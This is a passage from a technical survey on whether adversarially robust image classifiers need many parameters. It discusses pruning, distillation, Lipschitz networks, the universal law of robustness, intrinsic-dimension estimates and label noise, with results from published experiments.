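Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the activation function and kept nearly the same data, with centres of length 1. A unit with incoming weights w outputs

[relu(w·x)]^q / ‖w‖^(q−1)

With q = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU unit. For an input of length 1, the output equals relu(w·x) times the (q − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. A unit with q = 3 therefore responds only weakly to inputs far from the direction of w.

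This changes what the units learn. When training starts from very small weights, the units at first mostly change direction. A unit whose output counts towards the positive class turns towards the positive examples that activate it, and each example pulls with a strength proportional to the cosine of its angle to the unit, raised to the power q − 1. With q = 1, all the examples pull equally, so the unit drifts towards the average of the positive centres. With q = 3, a centre at cosine 0.6 pulls four times as hard as one at cosine 0.3. As the unit turns towards the nearer centre, that centre's pull grows, and the unit tends to end up pointing at it alone.

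The classifier built from class averages fails against perturbations of radius just above 1/√k, while the one built from single centres withstands perturbations of radius up to almost √2/2, which is half the separation. For ten clusters, these radii are 0.32 and 0.71.

Min and Vidal proved these radii for idealised versions of the two classifiers. They conjecture that training produces these classifiers, but their theorem about how units turn covers only the early phase of training, when the data are the exact cluster centres. Their experiments agreed with the conjecture for networks of 2,000 units trained on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. They also trained networks of 500 units to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Raising q made these networks more robust and slightly more accurate on unaltered digits, although the units did not learn individual digits.

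Frei and colleagues' construction shows that ordinary ReLU units can already represent a robust classifier for such clusters. The new activation also changes which functions a network can represent, but it isn't needed to represent a robust one. Both analyses are about training on unaltered inputs, and neither shows that adversarial training would fail to find the robust network.

### Pruning a large robust network into a small one

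Pruning can test whether small networks that fail under adversarial training have enough capacity to be robust. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, adversarially trained a large network while gradually removing whole filters. Their method alternates between finding the nearest network with the desired number of filters and continuing adversarial training with a penalty for distance from that network. Removing whole filters leaves an ordinary small network, so a network that was small from the start could have the same weights.

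On MNIST with δ = 0.3, their smallest network had the same layer sizes as Mądry and colleagues' smallest network. The table lists standard accuracy first, then robust accuracy. The parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Width | Parameters | Trained directly | Pruned from width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 13,500 | 11.35% / 11.35% | 97.31% / 92.16% |
| 2 | about 53,000 | 11.35% / 11.35% | 98.31% / 93.93% |
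| 4 | about 207,000 | 98.15% / 91.38% | 98.87% / 94.27% |
| 8 | about 822,000 | 98.85% / 93.51% | – |

When trained directly, the two smallest networks gave the same answer for every image. Mądry and colleagues attributed this kind of collapse to limited capacity, but pruning shows that the smallest design has enough capacity for 92% robust accuracy. For a target of 90%, the training size in this experiment is about 207,000 parameters, while the representation size is at most 13,500, about 15 times smaller.

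Ye and colleagues tried to train the smallest network directly, using seven ways of setting the initial weights and several optimisation methods, with ten runs of each. Only two combinations avoided the collapse, one of them in a single run out of ten, and the resulting networks were much less accurate than the pruned one. In another experiment, a width-2 network given the initial weights of a width-8 network reached 90.19% robust accuracy, but initial weights from width 4 or 16 led to the usual collapse. Direct training can therefore work from some starting points, but they are hard to find.

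On CIFAR-10 with δ = 8/255, pruning helped much less. These results are for versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. The pruned column shows the most robust result among the larger networks that pruning started from, and the last column shows networks trained without attacks.

| Share of full width | Adversarially trained directly | Pruned from a wider network | Ordinary training, standard accuracy |
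|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.52% / 38.01% | 84.23% |
| 1/8 | 71.16% / 42.45% | 73.36% / 43.17% | 87.05% |
| 1/4 | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.85% / 47.19% | 91.93% |
| 1/2 | 77.26% / 47.28% | 81.83% / 48.00% | 93.11% |
| 1 | 82.71% / 49.31% | – | 94.80% |

Pruning raised robust accuracy by 0.7 to 3.6 points over direct training. The narrowest pruned network, with about 1/256 of the weights, remained 11.3 points below the full network. That gap might reflect a limit on capacity, or pruning may have missed better weights.

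Whether reducing a network's size hurts robust accuracy more than standard accuracy depends on how the loss is measured. Over the same range of widths, ordinary networks lost 10.6 points of standard accuracy, almost the same number of points as the pruned network lost in robust accuracy. Proportionally, robust accuracy fell more, because the pruned network lost 23% of the full network's robust accuracy while the ordinary networks lost 11% of their standard accuracy. But standard error grew more in proportion, tripling while robust error rose by less than a quarter.

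The narrow pruned network also lost 18 points of standard accuracy. Of the images it classified correctly, 59% stayed correct under attack, against 60% for the full network. As in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, size mainly affected how well the network classified images at all. (Ye and colleagues chose when to stop training by looking at the test images, which probably makes all these accuracies somewhat too high.)

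### Removing single weights

*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) removes individual weights from a trained network instead of whole filters. Earlier methods usually removed the smallest weights. HYDRA gives each weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss on attacked images. It then keeps the weights with the highest scores and trains them further.

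They tested it on VGG-16, a convolutional network with 15.3 million parameters in their version. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 extra images, with δ = 8/255. The table again gives standard and robust accuracy.

| Weights kept | Number kept | Sparse network trained from scratch | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15.3 million | 82.7% / 51.9% | – |
| 10% | 1.5 million | 74.7% / 45.6% | 80.5% / 49.5% |
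| 5% | 770,000 | 71.5% / 42.3% | 78.9% / 48.7% |
| 1% | 153,000 | 34.4% / 24.6% | 73.2% / 41.7% |

Cutting the number of weights twentyfold lowered standard accuracy by 3.8 points and robust accuracy by 3.2 points. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 48.3% for the full network and 44.8% for the one with 5% of the weights, so the result doesn't depend on a weak attack. A hundredfold cut lowered both standard and robust accuracy by about ten points.

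Sehwag and colleagues report that even in the 1% network, storing the weights with 8 bits each lowers standard and robust accuracy by less than half a point each. The 153,000 weights then take up 1.2 million bits, and recording their positions takes about as many more. The total, roughly 2.5 million bits, is about 1/200 of what the full network takes up at 32 bits per weight.

The effect of removing weights on robustness varied widely between datasets. On SVHN, a Wide ResNet's robust accuracy rose from 60.1% to 62.8% after it lost 90% of its weights. A network with little spare capacity for the ordinary task also has little for robustness. On ImageNet with δ = 4/255, a 50-layer residual network's robust accuracy fell from 32.0% to 21.4% when it kept 5% of its weights and to 13.0% when it kept 1%. Its standard accuracy fell from 60.2% to 47.1% and 31.5%, respectively.

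Sehwag and colleagues also removed 75% of the connections in a small VGG network with 460,000 parameters and trained it from scratch. With ordinary training, the sparse network kept 92% of the dense network's standard accuracy, but with adversarial training it kept only 74% of the dense network's robust accuracy. The difference was smaller for larger networks. Because the sparse networks didn't start from a large trained network, these results concern the size needed to train a classifier, and the size needed to represent one may behave differently.

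Another experiment started from a VGG-16 with 95.0% standard accuracy and no robust accuracy. Deleting half its weights, without changing the rest, gave a network with 43.5% robust accuracy. The search used attacked images to decide which weights to delete, so it was a kind of adversarial training that deleted weights instead of changing them. The resulting network still had about 7.6 million weights, so it wasn't small, but it shows how close robust weights can be to the non-robust ones that ordinary training finds.

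The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes work in which naive compression can make a network less robust, while compression methods that take robustness into account preserve both standard and robust accuracy.

### Small students of robust teachers

Distillation passes on a large network's predictions instead of its weights. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, trained a small student network to minimise

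divergence between student(x + u) and teacher(x)

where u is an attack on the student. The student sees the attacked image and has to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives for the original. In ordinary adversarial training, the target would be the correct label with a probability of 100%.

The student was MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, and the teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 50.22% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, more than its teacher's 44.46%. When the student copied the teacher on unaltered images alone, it reached 38.21%. Students gained no robustness from teachers that had none.

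A more robust teacher doesn't always help a student that sees only unaltered images. Goldblum and colleagues found that a Wide ResNet teacher with 56.61% robust accuracy and 20 times the student's parameters produced a student with only 21.69% robust accuracy. Attacking the student during distillation fixed this. With suitable teachers, the students also beat directly trained MobileNetV2 networks on both standard and robust accuracy. The tests used PGD, so the robust accuracy figures may be too high.

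These students became robust without inheriting a large network's weights, so a small network can be trained from scratch to be robust if it has better targets. A teacher's probabilities may be easier to match than hard labels, because an ambiguous image can have a target of 60% cat and 40% dog. Neither pruning nor distillation contradicts the universal law, because a small network can be smooth if it doesn't fit the noise in its training labels.

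In most of these experiments, the best small networks were made using a large network's weights or predictions. Ye and colleagues suggest that small networks get stuck where large ones keep improving. Getting a small robust network may therefore require training a large one first, which makes size important in practice even if the final classifier doesn't need it. A few small networks were successfully trained directly on MNIST, so the large network isn't strictly necessary, and a better training method might remove the need for it.

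### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Some networks are built from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1. If such a network has two classes and outputs 0.3, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 0.3 can change its answer. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of inputs for which the answer is correct and guaranteed not to change within that radius. Unlike accuracy under PGD, it can't overestimate robust accuracy.

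Béthune and colleagues argued in 2022 that classifiers limited to 1-Lipschitz scores can still represent any decision boundary, however irregular. Any classifier can use the signed distance to its decision boundary as its score. This score, which von Berg and colleagues also used, has L = 1, leaves every decision unchanged, and certifies the largest possible radius at every input.

The argument covers all 1-Lipschitz functions, so it doesn't show how large a network has to be to compute one. Limiting each layer separately can also make certified radii smaller than necessary. For example, |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x) has L = 1, but each of the two layers of weights that compute it can stretch distances by a factor of √2, so the layer-by-layer bound on L is 2. Halving the score lowers the bound to 1 without changing any decision, but it also halves every certified radius. A unit that outputs the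 absolute value directly avoids this loss.

In practice, larger 1-Lipschitz networks have done better. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built 1-Lipschitz networks from weight matrices that preserve lengths and an activation function based on the absolute value, and replaced convolutions with shifts of the image features. They scaled these networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet and reported certified accuracy up to 8% higher than earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1. The new design and training method may account for part of that gain, but the result suggests that large networks still help in practice when L is fixed at 1. A larger network may represent a better 1-Lipschitz score, or it may be easier to train.

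### Fewer classes instead of fewer parameters

In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) found that simpler classifiers, meaning those with fewer output classes, are more robust. They adversarially trained versions of the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with between two and ten labels, merging the remaining categories into "other". They then tested every version on the same two-way question, such as whether an image shows a dog. Going from ten labels to six made little difference, but networks with four or two were clearly more robust. Without adversarial training, more detailed labels slightly improved accuracy on the same question.

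The networks were almost identical in size, so this result is not direct evidence of how many parameters robustness needs. It even fits the capacity hypothesis, since a network of fixed size may have more capacity left for robustness when its task is easier.

Qian and colleagues then combined ten two-class networks into one ten-class classifier. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 44.4%, compared with 43.2% for a single ResNet-18. The combined classifier has simpler parts but about ten times as many parameters, and Qian and colleagues did not compare it with a single network of that size.

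## Whether the theories predict the measured effect of size

Under the universal law, a smooth function that fits noisy labels very closely needs about nd parameters. In a discussion they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke compared this number with results from the MNIST experiment of Mądry and colleagues. In that experiment, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million.

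For MNIST, nd is 47 million, well above the observed sizes. Because the pixels of a digit are far from independent, Bubeck and Sellke replaced d with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which lowers the prediction to between 1 and 10 million. They point out that this is much closer to the observed sizes than what the classical rule of one parameter per training example gives.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the law gives a minimum size for a robust network and 200,000 parameters is below it. Ye and colleagues' pruned network has 92% robust accuracy with about 13,500 parameters, fewer than the number of training images.

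The prediction also leaves out the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke suggest counting as noise the couple of percent of digits that good models get wrong. For two classes with 2% of labels wrong, σ² is about 0.08. An exact smooth fit needs about σ²nd parameters, so the predicted range drops to between 70,000 and 700,000. That range also overlaps the observed one. Because the prediction can change thirteenfold and still roughly agree with the experiment, the agreement is a weak test of the theory.

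ImageNet has 14 million images with about 200,000 values each. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that its effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000 and estimated that a robust network needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had 10⁸ to 10⁹ at the time, which may be why none was robust. But in the same discussion they cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension. Multiplying 40 by the number of images gives 560 million parameters, and networks of that size already existed.

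### How many dimensions images have

Most estimates of effective dimension use distances between neighbouring images. On a surface of dimension k, the number of data points within a small distance r of a point grows like r^k, so one can estimate k from the distances to the nearest few neighbours. The method works poorly when k is large, because even the nearest neighbours are then far away.

*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) tested this method on artificial images with a known dimension of 100 and got estimates of 35 to 40. The paper's own method uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. When an image has only a little noise, the model's correction points straight back to the surface on which the clean images lie. Together, many such corrections cover every direction that leads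 off the surface, and subtracting the number of independent directions among them from d gives k.

The diffusion method gave an estimated dimension of 98 for the artificial images. On MNIST it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, while the neighbour method gave 13 to 14 for the whole dataset. The diffusion estimates for MNIST are the largest that Stanczuk and colleagues found among many images of each digit, so a typical image may have a lower dimension.

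They also compressed images of digits into short lists of numbers and reconstructed the images from those lists. The reconstruction error kept falling steeply beyond 14 numbers and levelled off near their own estimate. However, *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) describes earlier work that reconstructed digits accurately from as few as five numbers. How many numbers are needed depends partly on how much detail the reconstruction has to keep.

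Some methods instead overestimate intrinsic dimension. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), estimates for images of the digit 1 ranged from 8 to 85. The method that gave 85 also gave 26 for photographs of a sculpted face that probably vary in only three ways.

The next table gives nd under these estimates. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) quotes the neighbour ranges from earlier work, and its own method also uses the angles between neighbours.

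| Dataset | Basis of the estimate | Effective dimension | nd |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | neighbour distances | 7–13 | 0.4–0.8 million |
| MNIST | diffusion model | 66–152 | 4–9 million |
| MNIST | number of pixels | 784 | 47 million |
| CIFAR-10 | neighbour distances | 13–26 | 0.7–1.3 million |
| CIFAR-10 | distances and angles, two classes | 16–34 | 0.8–1.7 million |
| CIFAR-10 | number of colour values | 3,072 | 154 million |
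| ImageNet | neighbour distances | 26–43 | 360–600 million |
| ImageNet | distances and angles, two classes | 21–59 | 290–820 million |
| ImageNet | Bubeck and Sellke's assumption | about 700–7,000 | 10–100 billion |

Bubeck and Sellke based their estimate of ImageNet's dimension on the number of pixels. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) gives a reason to doubt this method. For some datasets, shrinking the images reduced the number of pixels faster than it reduced the estimated dimension.

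Even a perfect estimate of k wouldn't be enough to determine the d in the law, because d measures how little smooth functions vary over the data. Peter notes that his theorems hold on spaces without coordinates, where d is only a number in the concentration assumption. Scale also affects d. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a sphere of radius 1/3 behaves as if it had nine times its actual dimension. *The Price of Robustness* lists as open questions how far real datasets have this kind of concentration and whether the law fails when the effective dimension is small.

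### Whether the law's conditions hold

The law could fail to predict the effect of size either because its prediction is loose or because it doesn't apply to adversarial training.

| Condition or quantity in the law | Adversarial training in practice | Effect of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | an estimated 3.3% of labels are wrong in common datasets | weakens the prediction, because there is little noise |
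| Training error below the noise level | true in some experiments but not in others | makes the law inapplicable where training error is higher |
| Changes measured in ℓ2 | attacks usually measured in ℓ∞ | weakens the prediction |
| Lipschitz constant L | experiments measure robust accuracy on new images | makes the law inapplicable to robust accuracy without a further assumption |
| A close fit to all n examples | up to 300 million synthetic images, each used once or twice | makes the law inapplicable unless the network still fits the noise |

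*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence on whether adversarially trained networks reach a training error below the noise level. After ordinary training, a 50-layer residual network classified 99.98% of its unaltered training images correctly. Adversarial training at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 lowered this to 97.23%, and the resulting error of 2.8% is close to the estimated noise. At a radius of 1, accuracy fell to 86.03%, and the law doesn't apply because an error of 14% is far above any plausible share of wrong labels.

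Sanyal and colleagues also gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted every label. A network adversarially trained with δ = 0.3 misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. They take this as evidence that adversarial training avoids fitting noise.

But 15% of MNIST is 9,000 images. Even if a tenth of the random labels were right by chance, about 8,100 were wrong, or 13.5% of all labels. The network's training error was 1.7%, well below this noise level, so it fitted roughly 7,100 of the wrong labels. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always avoid the law's conditions.

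The choice of norm can also change the prediction considerably. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a version of the law holds for ℓ∞. The distance between two inputs is never larger in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2, so a function's Lipschitz constant is at least as large in ℓ∞, and the lower bound on L carries over. But the bound is less demanding in ℓ∞ because the inputs are much closer together in that norm.

For Gaussian inputs with MNIST's n and d, two inputs are typically 1.4 apart in ℓ2 but only about 0.17 apart in ℓ∞. A function that outputs +1 at one and −1 at the other therefore needs an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of about 12, however many parameters it has. Ignoring constants, the existing law's bound of √(nd/p) exceeds 12 only when p is below about 330,000. The corresponding threshold in ℓ2 is 24 million. A proof designed for ℓ∞ might give a larger threshold, but the existing law's prediction of nd parameters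 doesn't automatically extend to ℓ∞ attacks.

The comparison also assumes, as Bubeck and Sellke do, that low robust error on new data implies a small L, which needn't be true. More and colleagues call for experiments on their own theorem about robust error, and note that the theorem would involve the number of parameters only with an extra assumption such as isoperimetry.

Synthetic images make nd far larger than the parameter count of any network in these experiments. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 network, with 366 million parameters, on 300 million distinct synthetic images. With d = 3,072, nd is about 920 billion. Even with an effective dimension of 13 in place of d, the product is 3.9 billion, more than ten times the number of parameters. This doesn't contradict the law, because a network trained on each image only once or twice has little opportunity to memorise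 wrong labels.

### Label noise as a cause of vulnerability

Fitting noise could still make networks fragile, as the law predicts, even though the law's conditions often fail. Sanyal and colleagues proved that it does so in a simple setting. Suppose the data lie in N balls of radius r, with an equal share of the data in each, and all inputs in a ball belong to the same class. With enough training examples, every ball contains at least one with a wrong label. A classifier that fits all the labels is wrong at that example, which is within 2r of every other point in the ball. An adversary who can move inputs by up to 2r can therefore cause an error on every input. With 100 balls and 1% of labels wrong, 92,000 examples are enough to put a wrong label in every ball with 99% probability.

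The theorem holds for classifiers of every size, so a larger network doesn't help on such data. The only remedy is not to fit the wrong labels. The universal law instead describes data whose training inputs are far apart, where a large network can fit a wrong label with a bump that barely affects its output on other inputs.

CIFAR-10 doesn't meet the theorem's conditions at the usual attack radius. Yang and colleagues found no test image within 0.220 of a training image with a different label, while the adversary can move each colour value by only 0.031. So the adversary can't turn a test image into a mislabelled training image. If wrong labels make CIFAR-10 networks fragile, they must distort the decision boundary far from the mislabelled images.

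Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. When the added noise had variance 1, a network could fit all the labels and still have almost no standard error over a range of label noise levels, but its robust error rose sharply. The attack couldn't reach the mislabelled examples themselves, because it could change each pixel by only 0.25, and two examples made from the same picture typically differ by almost 5 in some pixel.

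On the full MNIST dataset, too, label noise raised robust error much faster than standard error. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows theoretically that models that fit noise and still predict well can be extremely vulnerable to adversarial attack, even when the true function is smooth. Natural labelling mistakes may do less damage, since they harmed robustness less than uniformly random ones in the experiments of *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022).

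Sanyal and colleagues argue that removing wrong labels isn't enough to make a network robust, because ordinary training also tends to produce boundaries that are too simple. In one example, the data lie in small discs centred on points of the form (a, a) for one class and (a, a + 1) for the other, where a is a whole number. A diagonal line separates the classes but passes about 0.35 from every centre. A chessboard pattern, which labels each point by whether the coordinates of the nearest grid point add up to an even number, has boundaries 0.5 from every centre.

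Whether robustness takes more capacity in this example depends on how one measures capacity. The class of classifiers that contains the chessboard has a slightly lower VC dimension than the class of lines, but a ReLU network needs more units to represent a chessboard than a line.

### Whether the necessary size grows with n and d

According to the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their CIFAR-10 experiments, a classifier needs fewer parameters to reach a given robust accuracy when it has more training images. With their best synthetic images, 65% robust accuracy takes about 250 million parameters if there are 10 million images, but only about 10 million parameters if there are 100 million images. If nd set the size needed, ten times as many images would require ten times as many parameters.

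The formula's estimate of 10 million parameters is probably too low, because small networks trained on very many images did worse than the formula predicts. But if parameters had to grow in proportion to the number of images, the network would need 2.5 billion, and the formula is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 250. Under the universal law, more examples mean more noise to fit, but in these experiments they mostly gave the network more information about which features are robust.

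This is evidence against using nd to predict robust accuracy, but it doesn't test the law. A proper test would use labels with a known amount of noise, require every network to fit them equally closely, and find the smallest smooth network at each of several values of n. Shmalo's small experiment with random labels came closest, but it varied only the width, not n or d.

Training on the same photographs at several resolutions could test whether d should be the pixel count or an effective dimension. Doubling the height and width quadruples the number of pixels but may barely change the effective dimension. The pixel count would be the right d if the smallest smooth network also became four times as large, and an effective dimension would be the better choice if the network's size hardly changed.

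### What the exponential bounds predict

At CIFAR-10's dimension and separation, the worst-case bound of Li and colleagues is about 10³⁰⁸ parameters. A network with 366 million parameters reached 73.71% robust accuracy, which doesn't contradict the bound because the theorem shows only that some linearly separable data need that many parameters. The result shows that the labels of photographs are unlike the typical labelling in the proof. On most labellings, a network of practical size would be robust on barely more than half of the points, which is barely better than guessing between two classes.

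The exponential bounds don't explain the measured effect of size either. Doubling a network of 300 million parameters would make no measurable difference on a typical lattice labelling in 3,072 dimensions, but it adds about 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

Some photographs could still be exponentially hard even if most aren't. The best candidates are the 1,902 attacked test images that Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified even though the original labels still fitted. If larger networks keep getting more of these images right, the images aren't exponentially hard, but if the same ones are misclassified at every network size, exponential hardness is one possible reason.

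Li and colleagues' lower bound for data on a curved surface depends on the data's effective dimension, k. For CIFAR-10's separation, the bound exceeds one parameter only when k is above about 138, but the table's estimates of k are between 13 and 34. If neighbour distances underestimate CIFAR-10's dimension as badly as they seem to underestimate MNIST's, k could be between 140 and 280. The bound would then be between about two parameters and more than 10²¹, a range too wide to be useful.

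### Telling capacity from data and optimisation

If larger networks learn more from the same images, a shortage of data could also explain why they do better. To separate this effect from that of capacity, one could train a small network on an unlimited supply of new, good images. If it matched a large network, it already had enough capacity. If it stopped improving before then, with the same robust error on training and test images, more data would be unlikely to help.

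Bartoldson and colleagues' smallest network, with 6 million parameters, seems to have been limited by its size, since it was underfitting. For larger networks, the evidence points more towards a shortage of data. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network was large enough to be robust on most of its training photographs, but it was not robust on most new ones. Gowal and colleagues also gained more robustness from extra images than from a network seven times larger.

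If small networks fail to become robust because of optimisation, another method should find robust weights for a network of the same size, as pruning did on MNIST. In Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, pruning closed between a tenth and a half of the gap between narrow networks and the full-width one, depending on the width. At least that much of the gap was due to training. The rest could come from limited capacity or from pruning failing to find the best weights.

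Bubeck and Sellke believe that versions of their law might hold without label noise, but that proving them would require analysing how networks learn as well as what they can represent. Such a law would explain why small networks fail in practice even if robust weights exist for them.

Proving a capacity limit on real images would mean ruling out every choice of weights, which is infeasible for all but tiny networks. The best practical evidence would be if direct training with unlimited data, pruning, and distillation all stalled at about the same robust accuracy for a given small architecture, on both training and new images.
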